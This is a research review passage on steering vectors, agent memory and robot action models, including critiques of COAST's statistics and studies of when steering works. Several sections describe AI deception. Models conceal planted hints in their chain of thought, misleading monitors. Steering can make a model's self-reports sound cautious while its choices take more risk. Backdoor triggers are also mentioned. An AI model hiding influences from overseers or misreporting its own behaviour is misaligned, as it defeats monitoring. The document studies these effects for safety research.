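Text has the advantage that a person can read it and notice errors, which can be serious. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solve 200 puzzles that required working out how one coloured grid turns into another. The model kept a list of lessons as it went. In this run, the researchers showed it failed attempts as well as successes, expecting it to use the failures to remove bad lessons.

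The model turned patterns in the failed programs into new rules. Two of the five final lessons described shifting some strokes of "glyph-like" shapes to "normalize the glyph", but no puzzle involved anything like this. Zhang and colleagues traced the idea to a line of code that kept appearing in failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row, a bug the model had mistaken for a rule of the puzzles.

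That single run was chosen to illustrate a problem, so it can't show how common invented rules are. Failed attempts can also be useful in text form. According to *ReasoningBank* (2025), a memory of written strategies benefited from them on online shopping tasks.

The larger problem seems to be repeated rewriting. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of puzzles when it had to keep rewriting its lessons and 76.6% when it kept the original attempts. This also affects the comparison with vectors, because the written advice and workflows in the ALFWorld table are both distilled lessons. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 completed 54% of ALFWorld tasks with no memory, 65% with workflows and 90% with summaries of the individual attempts. Retrieved vectors might therefore look worse against a stronger text memory, although small models may struggle to use so much text.

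A compromise is to store each lesson with the attempt it came from. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied tasks that an agent solved in three out of three attempts without memory but failed with it. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed, and the most common fault was that the lesson was wrong. Linking each lesson to its original attempt let the agent check the lesson before acting on it. Average scores over eight test sets were 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. On ALFWorld's unseen set, the score rose from 94.3 to 98.8, so the method also works in new rooms, though the score had little room to improve.

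### How a stored dislike becomes a like

Storing a statement as a vector can reverse its meaning. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) stored statements such as "I can't stand jazz music." as vectors in two Qwen3.5 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activations on an ordinary follow-up message when the statement comes before it and when some reference text does. In a later conversation on a similar topic, Jumle's method adds the vector back, without the original statement in the prompt.

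Whether the dislike remains depends on the reference, as a simplified example with two coordinates shows. The first coordinate is how strongly jazz is present, and the second is attitude. Suppose "I can't stand jazz" gives (5, −1), "I'm a huge jazz fan" gives (5, 1), and "I can't stand rock" gives (0, −1). The last column shows the results for the 9-billion-parameter model, where a positive number means its replies moved away from the disliked thing.

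| Reference | Vector in the example | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite statement | (0, −2) | +0.25 |
| Dislikes of similar things | (5, 0) | −0.37 |
| No statement | (5, −1) | −0.31 |

Subtracting the opposite statement from "I can't stand jazz" cancels the subject and leaves the attitude. Subtracting statements of similar dislikes cancels the attitude, because they all contain "can't stand", and leaves only jazz. If nothing is subtracted, both remain, but the subject is much stronger. Models represent negation weakly, so steering towards "not jazz" mostly steers towards jazz.

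A model pushed towards jazz will tend to recommend it in a conversation about what to play while cooking. The larger model suggested "Jazz Classics: Miles Davis, Bill Evans, or Chet Baker" to a user who had said they couldn't stand jazz. When a user says they like something, pushing the model towards that subject also fits the user's attitude, and all three references worked in the right direction.

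The test covered only eight dislikes, one of which Jumle excluded for the smaller model, and AI judges scored the replies. But Jumle set the predictions before running the test, the reversal appeared in both models, and judges from two other model families agreed.

### What this means for stored mistakes

Both methods of storing past mistakes subtract a failure from a success at the same problem or within the same attempt. This resembles subtracting the opposite statement, so the subject should mostly cancel and the sign should remain. Subtracting the average of other failures instead, to isolate what was special about each failure, would risk repeating the jazz error, because the vector would represent the subject of the mistake and could push the model towards it.

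A later step can still get the vector's sign wrong. Zhao and colleagues' method relies on the success and failure labels to orient its principal component correctly. Gupta and Kumar's lookup can return a vector that points the wrong way even if every stored correction is sound.

Jumle also found that models used facts stored as vectors properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96 to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. For example, after a user mentioned a dog called Pepper, the stored vector mostly had no effect or made the model repeat "Pepper". Jumle's explanation is that a model normally draws whatever information the current question needs from the fact in the prompt, whereas a stored vector is one fixed average that can't change with the question.

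Adding a fixed vector suits habits such as repeating a rejected command, because the remedy is much the same each time. Correcting many maths errors takes a specific fact. Knowing that √25 is 5 fixes one line of one problem, and an average over mistakes from other problems is unlikely to contain that fact. The rollback method is therefore more likely to work by giving the model a second try at an uncertain step than by supplying the missing correction.

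## Failed actions in robot control models

A vision-language-action model moves a robot, whereas the language agents in the last section type commands. It takes camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs a short series of movements. The robot carries out some of them, and the model then plans again from new images.

These models usually build on a network trained on images and text from the web. Another component, often called the action expert, produces the movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60% at new ones.

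In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) suspected that the model often has the information it needs but the action expert fails to use it. Their method, COAST, records the action expert's activations at one layer during successful and failed attempts at a task. It then uses both sets to change the activations in later attempts.

### How a conceptor filters activations

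A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions along which a set of activations varies a lot and shrinks the rest. To build one, Miao and colleagues subtract the average activation from each activation, compute the covariance matrix R of the results, and take

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α is a setting called the aperture. If the activations have variance λ along one of the main axes of R, C multiplies that axis by λ/(λ + α⁻²). This is close to 1 when the variance is large and close to 0 when it is small.

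COAST builds one conceptor from successes, C₊, and one from failures, C₋. The matrix I − C₋ does the opposite of C₋, keeping the directions that failures use little. A soft version of "and" then combines the two, so that a direction survives only if both matrices keep it:

C = (C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Suppose α = 1 and activations have two coordinates. Successes and failures both vary a lot along the first coordinate, but only successes vary much along the second.

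| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in successes | 9 | 4 |
| Variance in failures | 9 | 0.25 |
| Success conceptor | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Failure conceptor | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Identity minus failure conceptor | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Combined conceptor | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The model blends the filtered activation with the original using h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh. With β = 0.3, the first coordinate shrinks to 73% of its value and the second to 90%, so (4, 2) becomes (2.9, 1.8).

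COAST shrinks nearly the whole activation instead of adding a vector to it. It spares the directions used in successes but not in failures. In π0.5, the main model in the study, those directions make up about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions, so most of the activation shrinks by nearly the full β, usually 0.1 or 0.3.

COAST also subtracts each group's average before building the conceptors, so they don't capture the difference between the averages. If failures centre on (3, 1) and successes on (1, 1), with the same spread, their conceptors are identical.

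### Success rates with and without steering

Miao and colleagues built conceptors from about 15 attempts per task and tested them on the same tasks with new starting conditions, the first level of transfer. They used three simulators. MetaWorld has short tabletop tasks, LIBERO-10 has longer household tasks, and RoboCasa has kitchens whose layout and objects change. Diffusion Policy, in the last row, is a robot controller without a vision-language backbone.

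| Model and benchmark | Tasks | No steering | Difference in means | One conceptor | Conceptor per step | Trials per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 26 | 57% | 68% | 81% | 82% | 30 stated, probably 15 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 27 | 57% | – | 70% | 67% | 16 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 10 | 43% | 47% | 76% | 80% | 30 stated, probably 15 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 9 | 62% | 71% | 84% | 84% | 30 stated, probably 15 |
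| π0.5, RoboCasa | 7 | 40% | 42% | 55% | 55% | 30 stated, probably 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 7 | 59% | 62% | 75% | 71% | 30 stated, probably 15 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 7 | 32% | 36% | 45% | 46% | 30 |

"Per step" refers to the steps in which most of these models refine random numbers into movements. π0.5 takes ten steps. On a real robot arm, steering π0.5 raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points over three tasks, with 15 trials each.

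The gains are large, but some were probably measured with 15 trials per task. Nearly all the success rates for individual tasks in the rows marked "probably 15" are multiples of 1/15, whereas with 30 trials about half should be odd multiples of 1/30, such as 43% or 57%. The unsteered LIBERO success rates also match, task by task, those of the attempts that Miao and colleagues used to build the conceptors.

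The choice of settings matters even more. The paper says they were chosen on separate attempts, but also describes the MetaWorld figures as the best result over a range of settings. For π0.5, there were nine combinations of α and β. If steering did nothing and the true success rate were 57%, the best of nine sets of 15 independent trials would still have an average success rate of about 76%.

A control that used random directions with the same pattern of shrinking scored 55% on the 26 MetaWorld tasks, against 80% for the conceptor in the same comparison. Miao and colleagues say they also took the best setting for the control, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the conceptor's advantage.

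But the average combines tasks on which the random control had opposite effects. On ten mostly difficult tasks that are listed separately, the control raised the success rate from 36% to 61%, while the conceptor raised it to 79%. On the other 16, the control must have lowered it from about 71% to 51%. Some of the rise on the ten tasks probably comes from picking the best setting, and some from unlucky unsteered runs. So on tasks where the model rarely succeeds, much of COAST's apparent gain may have little to do with the directions it found.

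The choice of models also limits what the results mean. Fully trained models rarely fail on MetaWorld and LIBERO, so Miao and colleagues used versions from early in fine-tuning. The π0.5 version used on LIBERO had completed 2,000 of 30,000 steps. More training alone would fix many of the early versions' failures. The RoboCasa models were fully trained, and their gains were smaller, at 13 to 16 points.

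*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect from a later method, which adjusts a single feature when an attempt starts to resemble past failures. Success rates rose by about 10% relative to the unsteered models, so a rate of 50% would become 55%. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with COAST, and theirs had the highest average on one benchmark, so COAST's gain there was probably well below its gain on LIBERO.

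### Conceptors from one task on another

Miao and colleagues then used conceptors built on one task to steer π0.5 on another task in the same benchmark. This is the second level of transfer if the two tasks fail in the same way, which the experiment was meant to test. The team reports that conceptors from another task kept most of the benefit and sometimes worked better than conceptors built on the task itself.

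But the reported gains can't all be correct. Miao and colleagues define each gain as the change from the target task's unsteered success rate. For 8 of the 17 target tasks, adding the best reported gain to that rate gives more than 100%. The table shows three of these gains and one that is possible under either reading.

| Target task | Source of the conceptor | Reported gain | Target's unsteered rate plus gain | Source's unsteered rate plus gain |
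|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and cheese in basket | Two moka pots on stove | +67 | 80 + 67 = 147% | 20 + 67 = 87% |
| Cheese and butter in basket | Mug in microwave | +80 | 60 + 80 = 140% | 13 + 80 = 93% |
| Open drawer | Set up coffee mug | +60 | 53 + 60 = 113% | 13 + 60 = 73% |
| Close fridge | Move object to stove | +7 | 20 + 7 = 27% | 33 + 7 = 40% |

Every listed gain would be possible if the researchers mistakenly subtracted the source task's unsteered rate. This would also explain why the coffee-mug task, which has the lowest unsteered rate on RoboCasa, appears as the best source for five of the other six tasks.

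If that is what happened, the top-ranked borrowed conceptors truly raised success by an average of 29 points on LIBERO and 11 on RoboCasa, compared with 39 and 18 for each task's own conceptor. That would still be considerable transfer, but these borrowed conceptors were picked for their results, so one from a randomly chosen task would probably help less.

### What the correlations support

To explain the transfer, Miao and colleagues measured how far the target's failures use the same directions as the source's:

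overlap = tr(C₋ˢ C₋ᵗ) / tr((C₋ˢ)²)

Here s is the source task, t is the target, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the two failure conceptors are identical and 0 if they share no directions. It correlated with the gain from transfer at r = 0.30 on LIBERO and r = 0.49 on RoboCasa. For successes, the same measure correlated only weakly on both (|r| < 0.13). The paper concludes that shared failure patterns drive the transfer.

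A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation in gains, and one of 0.49 accounts for 24%. Even at face value, these correlations show only a tendency, so a developer who chose a stored conceptor by its failure overlap would often choose badly.

The evidence for the tendency is also weaker than the reported p-values of 0.0045 and 0.0011 imply. Those values are consistent with treating 90 pairs of tasks on LIBERO and 42 on RoboCasa as independent. But the pairs come from only ten LIBERO tasks and seven RoboCasa tasks, and each task appears in many pairs, so one unusual task could produce much of the correlation.

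If the correlations use the same faulty gains as the table, they may not reflect transfer at all. Subtracting the source's success rate makes a task that usually fails look like a good source. Such a task also supplies more failed attempts and fewer successful ones, which could affect its measured overlap with other tasks. Recalculating the gains would settle this. Comparing different sources for the same target would also help, because a target that usually fails has more room to improve whichever conceptor is used.

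### Are successes alike or different?

Miao and colleagues describe the activations from successful attempts in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that successes "cluster tightly and uniformly across tasks" while failures spread into "distinct, task-specific regions", which suggests that successes look alike across tasks and failures differ. In the next sentence they conclude nearly the reverse, that tasks share failure patterns while their successes are "largely disjoint".

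Both claims could be true in a narrow sense. The clusters come from a two-dimensional plot of where activations lie, while a conceptor represents the directions in which they vary. Activations from two tasks could occupy the same region of the plot and still vary in different directions, but then the plot would not be evidence that successes are disjoint.

The lack of a correlation for successes isn't evidence that failures are more alike than successes either. If successes were equally similar across all the tasks, their overlap would hardly vary between pairs, so it couldn't predict which pairs transfer well. Success patterns could then be widely shared, and even contribute to every transfer, without producing a correlation. At most, the results support the claim that conceptors transfer somewhat better between tasks whose failures overlap more.

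On LIBERO, a conceptor built only from successes raised π0.5's success rate to 63%, and including failures raised it to 80%. On RoboCasa, the successes-only version did as well as the full method. Miao and colleagues also tried suppressing failure directions alone on four tasks that π0-FAST never completed in 16 attempts. The best settings reached success rates of 38%, 12%, 6% and 0%. The 38% is encouraging, but 6% is a single success, and this test had no random control.

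### Recognising failures on unfamiliar tasks

Failure detectors offer a more direct test of whether failures look alike across tasks. If they do, a detector trained on some tasks should work on others. *SAFE* trained small networks to detect failures from the activations of several robot models. Their average AUROC was 0.81 to 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.77 to 0.78 on new ones, a fairly small drop. When π0-FAST was failing, its activations fell in the same region of a plot for different tasks.

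A detector like this could be recognising that a robot has already dropped something, which is too late for steering. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for earlier signs of failure. They used Google's Gemini to label videos of the attempts with when each failure began and its type, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. They trained their detector only on activations up to that moment, and counted only alarms raised by then.

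The detection score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%. The table compares familiar and unfamiliar tasks on this score and on accuracy at naming the type of failure. The first three rows come from LIBERO-X, a harder simulated benchmark. Guessing would name the correct type 14% of the time on LIBERO-X and 20% of the time on the real robot.

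| What was unfamiliar | Caught in time, familiar | Caught in time, unfamiliar | Type correct, familiar | Type correct, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 68% | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Combination of skill and objects | 67% | 47% | 36% | 23% |
| Skill | 68% | 39% | 34% | 20% |
| Task on a real robot | 48% | 26% | 54% | 22% |

Early signs of failure are partly shared across tasks, but much of what a detector learns is specific to the tasks it saw. The ability to identify the type of failure transfers even less well, and on the real robot the classifier was barely above chance. It should have done better if a missed grasp looked the same in every task. This makes a strong version of the shared-failure claim less plausible, although Podolinsky and colleagues read activations from the vision-language network, while Miao and colleagues used the action expert.

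Podolinsky and colleagues mention steering that "improves task success" in their abstract, but they list the lack of any evaluation of it among their limitations. When the alarm goes off, the system pauses the model and moves the gripper a little, or has the model plan again, which isn't activation steering. They show a few attempts that succeed after a correction but don't report a success rate. The system chooses the correction based on the type of failure it predicts, and that prediction is usually wrong on unfamiliar tasks.

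*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) measures steering after a failure in a robot that follows directions through a building. The steering vector came from simulation. On the real robot, an operator switched it on after seeing the robot commit to a wrong choice or get stuck in a loop. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which matches 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials.

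The vector therefore seems to work outside the simulator that produced it. But these trials can't show whether steering does harm, because the operator used it only on attempts that had already failed. In the recovered attempts, the robot also got extra time, and a person had judged that something was wrong. Random vectors had almost no effect in simulation, but the real-world trials needed a similar control, in which the operator intervened at the same moments with a random vector or let the robot continue.

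## Tests of steering across many behaviours

Every case so far has concerned one failure, usually one that researchers had already managed to steer, so these cases can't show how often steering works on an untried behaviour. Finding that out requires testing one method on many behaviours and reporting the ones it doesn't change.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 behaviours in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They also measured the effect on each prompt separately, whereas earlier work had averaged the effects across prompts.

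### Forty behaviours, one prompt at a time

Tan and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues had tried on seven behaviours. Their 40 sets of multiple-choice questions cover traits such as sycophancy, narcissism and willingness to accept correction. They used 40% of each set to build a vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test the result. This split tests the first level of transfer, to new prompts from the same source. They ran the tests on Llama 2 7B Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat.

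To measure how a prompt responds, they took the model's raw scores for the two answers, called logits, and computed

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They then added λ times the vector at the last token, for seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the seven values of m. The slope of the line is the "steerability". If m is −1 when λ = −1, 0.5 when λ = 0 and 2 when λ = 1, the slope is 1.5. A slope of zero means the vector does nothing, and a negative slope means it pushes the model the wrong way.

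Slopes varied widely, even between prompts about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, almost half the prompts had a negative slope. An average can hide this. If 55 prompts have a slope of 2 and 45 have a slope of −1, the average is still positive, at 0.65. The share of negative slopes slightly overstates the problem, though, because it counts a prompt that barely moves the wrong way the same as one that moves a long way.

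Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the answer matching each behaviour was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word, which differed between behaviours. For many behaviours, this effect left most of the variation unexplained.

Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from the same problem, that a vector can work on one sample and fail on the next. Gao proposes that a concept has a central axis, and that the plane around it has sensitive sectors, where steering succeeds, and insensitive sectors, where the same steering fails. If that's right, no single vector will work on every prompt, however good the training data.

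### Changing the instructions around a question

Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, in either the system prompt or the user's message. They took vectors from one version of the prompt and applied them to another.

Across behaviours, the slopes with and without the added instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so a behaviour that responds well to steering under one prompt usually responds under another. But rank correlation only compares the order of the behaviours. The slopes themselves were lower on average with the added instructions, especially for Qwen, and a few behaviours that had responded well did much worse.

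Vectors also transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the difference in behaviour and how well the vectors transferred. Tan and colleagues point out that it is still awkward, because people mostly want steering for situations where the model doesn't already behave as they would like.

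Behaviours that were easier to steer in one model were generally easier to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), even though the models differ in size and training. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model. They suggest three reasons why steering might work poorly on a dataset: it may have too few questions or low-quality ones, the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several.

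### Warning signs in the training activations

Later work has confirmed that steering is unreliable and has made more progress in predicting where it fails. Braun's master's thesis, released in February 2026, tests steering on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 question sets of the same kind. It found that two geometric properties of the training activations predict reliable steering, as *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) had also reported.

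One is agreement between the training pairs, which Braun measured as the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (2, 6) and (2, −6), the average is still (2, 0), but the cosines fall to 0.32. Steering adds the same vector in both cases, but in the second, that vector contains only a small part of the difference between the two answers to any one question.

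The other property is separation along the steering direction, meaning the gap between the two groups' average projections compared with the spread within each group. Steering is less reliable when the groups overlap a lot.

Researchers can check both properties before steering, using activations they already have. Braun takes them as evidence that steering fails where a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. That fits the correlations, but low agreement can also have more mundane causes, such as bad questions or the letters that label the answers. When the letters are balanced, half the differences include the change from B to A and half the change from A to B. These changes cancel in the average but not in the individual differences, so agreement will look low whenever the letter affects the activation more than the behaviour does.

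Rewriting the training prompts probably won't help with a behaviour that is hard to steer. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that the resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that responded to one type tended to respond to the others.

### Predicting where steering will work

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a different predictor, based on the model's output stage. A technique called the logit lens feeds the activation from a middle layer straight into the output stage and shows which token ranks highest. Billa's measure, which requires no training, is the share of prompts for which that token is the correct next one, such as "cold" after "The opposite of hot is".

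Billa built simple two-way concepts, such as which continent a country is in, and tried to steer models towards one of the two answers. Across 24 concepts, the best lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For continents, lens accuracy reached about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For several concepts about odd and even numbers, lens accuracy stayed below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

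To sort the failures into types, Billa also trained a small network to correct the activation before it reached the output stage. If the correction recovers the answer, the layer must contain the answer in some form.

| Lens accuracy | Accuracy with the trained correction | What the layer contains | Prospects for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No usable trace of the answer yet | No method should work |
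| Low | High | The answer, in a form the output stage can't read | Difference in means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | The answer, in a form the output stage can read | Difference in means works |

Researchers often steer at the middle layer by default, but this can fail for facts. Billa tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Paris" to prompts about London. Steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but the same method had no effect at layer 13. An ordinary linear classifier did not help choose a layer, because it scored above 93% at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

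The headline correlations are somewhat inflated because they include concepts with a lens accuracy near zero, which also have a steering effect near zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. Across Billa's first, more varied groups of prompts, the correlation was only 0.18. Billa attributes that to differences in format and in the number of possible answers, but real failures differ in those ways too.

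All of the concepts also have one-word answers, which matters even more for this report. Steering a late layer towards a word that the output stage can already decode is close to raising that word's score directly. Sycophancy and looping can't be expressed as a single word, and they respond to steering at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, lens accuracy for Billa's concepts is zero for roughly the first 70% of the layers, while Bajwa and Poesio steered sycophancy best in that model at layers 6 to 10 of 32. Someone who chose a layer by lens accuracy would probably steer sycophancy at far too late a layer. In Billa's own test on refusal, in a small Llama model, steering worked at the middle layer.

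The agreement between models that Tan and colleagues saw also appears here. Lens accuracy in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted the effect of steering in the 8-billion-parameter Llama with a correlation of 0.85, so a developer could screen concepts on a small model with less compute. The models agree on which concepts respond to steering, but one recipe may not suit several models. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that start when a trigger appears in the prompt, in 16 models. No single push worked across a whole model family without breaking at least one model. Steering along a direction from a published backdoor detector did no better than steering in random directions.

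### Getting models to admit that they used a hint

Tan and colleagues built and tested each vector on the same set of questions, so when steering failed, they couldn't tell whether the vector was bad or the questions were hard to steer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations.

The researchers studied concealment in written reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. A model will often choose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, which misleads anyone monitoring that reasoning. The four hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a way to game the grader, and an improper tip from an insider.

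Nguyen and colleagues built vectors that should make the model mention the hint, in four ways:

- a difference in means between the model's own answers that did and didn't mention it
- a difference in means between invented answers of the two kinds
- an optimised vector that makes sentences mentioning the particular hint more likely
- an optimised vector with one general target, in which the model resolves to consider any hints in the problem.

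All four worked about equally well, but their effect depended on the model and the questions. Steering Gemma 3 12B raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor's hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-9B, changed little overall.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied vectors built with one hint to questions with another, and vectors built on one benchmark to the other two. This is second-level transfer, to other tasks that show the same failure. They compared each vector's effect on the new target with its effect on its own source, and with the effect of a vector built on that target.

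| What they swapped | Correlation with the vector's effect at its source | Correlation with the target's response to its own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Benchmark | 0.22 | 0.97 |

The benchmark a vector came from made little difference. For Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU had almost no effect on those benchmarks but increased admissions on GPQA. A vector's effect on its source benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on others, and a weak result there is a poor reason to discard it.

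Shared noise inflates the right-hand column, because Nguyen and colleagues measured both numbers on the same questions against the same unsteered answers. When they used separate halves of the questions, the correlations dropped to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for benchmarks. They calculate that the small samples account for the rest of the gap. This calculation is convincing for benchmarks but less so for hints, where the effects differ too little from one another to give a precise figure.

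More seriously, the experiments included no random vector of the same size as a control. If neither a vector's source nor the way it was made matters, the vectors may all contain a general tendency to mention influences, or adding a vector of this size in almost any direction may have a similar effect. For three of the four hints, the vectors in Gemma 3 12B resembled one another, with cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, which supports the first explanation. But the vector from BBH transferred well without resembling the other benchmarks' vectors. A random control would be easy to run, and the broad transfer is hard to interpret without one.

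The gain on GPQA was small partly because steering also had the opposite effect on many answers. With the professor's hint, it made 22% of Gemma 3 12B's answers start mentioning the hint and 16% stop. The wrong-way effect that Tan and colleagues found on some prompts evidently occurs in free text too. The result on MMLU is much clearer. Among answers that followed the hint, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%. The model followed the hint only slightly more often, rising from 32% of the time to 35%, so steering there mostly changed whether the model mentioned the hint.

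### Talking about risk and taking it

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that asking a steered model about itself is an easy way to check whether steering has worked, but can be badly misleading.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two games from psychology. The player chooses how many cards to turn over in one game and how many times to pump up a balloon in the other. In both, going further earns more but risks a loss. The models also answered two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. The researchers built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families, and steered each model in both directions along each vector. They divided the resulting change by the typical change from random vectors, and counted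 an effect as real only if this ratio was above 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on choices in the games | Median effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

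Vectors built from descriptions of a person, including those made with the persona-vector recipe described earlier, made the models describe themselves as bolder or more cautious but had no real effect on their choices in any of 40 tests. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed their choices but not their self-descriptions. Stronger steering didn't change this pattern. The methods also ranked in a similar order when the same material was used as prompts instead of vectors, so the gap between self-description and choice isn't specific to steering.

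Only the game instructions seemed to affect both, but this was largely an artefact of their wording. One instruction tells the model to "Flip as many cards as possible", so the vector partly encodes "choose a bigger number". Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for such shortcuts and removed them from the vector. The remaining vector had 32% of the original effect on choices, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random vectors at any strength.

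The vectors built from the models' own choices kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues moved them from one game to the other, a clear failure at the second level of transfer, although they otherwise look successful. The failure may reflect how the vectors were built, by comparing situations where the model would turn over many cards with situations where it would turn over few. The odds are presumably better in some of those situations than in others. A vector that represents good odds would make the model turn over more cards, but it wouldn't represent a taste for risk.

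The two kinds of vector are nearly perpendicular, so researchers can combine them. A blend of one choice vector and one questionnaire vector moved the models' reports and choices in the same direction in 91% of cases. When Kocielnik and colleagues reversed the questionnaire part, reports and choices moved in opposite directions 69 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model sound more cautious while it takes more risks. The researchers measured single decisions from the probabilities of possible answers, so results could differ on long agent tasks. Even so, a team that steers against a failure should measure the failure itself rather than the model's account of it.

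### One vector with four effects

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to two assumptions that researchers usually make when steering: that a longer vector produces more of the same behaviour, and that adding two vectors produces both behaviours.

For the first, Hewitt used gradient descent to train one vector v together with four strengths. At each strength, adding the vector (α₁v, α₂v, α₃v or α₄v) steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and towards no other. For the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

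This sounds stranger than it is. Neurons respond to thresholds, and a few of them can pick out one range of strengths. If x is the projection onto v, the expression

max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

is 1 when x = 2, and 0 when x is 1 or less or 3 or more. A later layer that computes something like this will react to a medium push and ignore both a weak one and a strong one. (This is only an illustration of how such an effect could arise, not an account of what happens in Hewitt's models.)

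The vectors in most of the earlier sections are averages, and Hewitt's experiments don't show that averages have unrelated effects at other strengths. Hewitt used gradient descent to search thousands of dimensions for a vector with exactly that property. A difference in means is calculated from a model's own activations, and nothing in the calculation favours such a vector. Hewitt expects this objection and replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that there is no good reason to call them more natural, and that optimised vectors steer better anyway. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters would need to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

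That's a fair challenge to the general theory, but a developer can ask more narrowly whether averages have erratic effects in practice. The risk-taking study provides some evidence. Most of its vectors are differences in means, and as their strength increased from 0.5 to 8, they produced more of the same effect or continued to have none. Its blends also mostly had the same effects as their parts. But in Panickssery and colleagues' tests, the sycophancy score fell slightly whether they added or subtracted the vector.

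Hewitt's result is a reason to test every strength that will be used rather than extrapolate from one. This is especially important for methods where the size of the push depends on the activation, such as caps or the mirror method from the section on lying. These methods apply a range of strengths in a single answer, so a good average result could hide odd effects at the extremes.

A vector can also steer a model towards a concept without containing what researchers take to be the model's representation of it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into the features of a sparse autoencoder. With each of four steering methods, the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Either the vectors work in some other way, or the autoencoder's features are a poor guide to what the model uses, or both.

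### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

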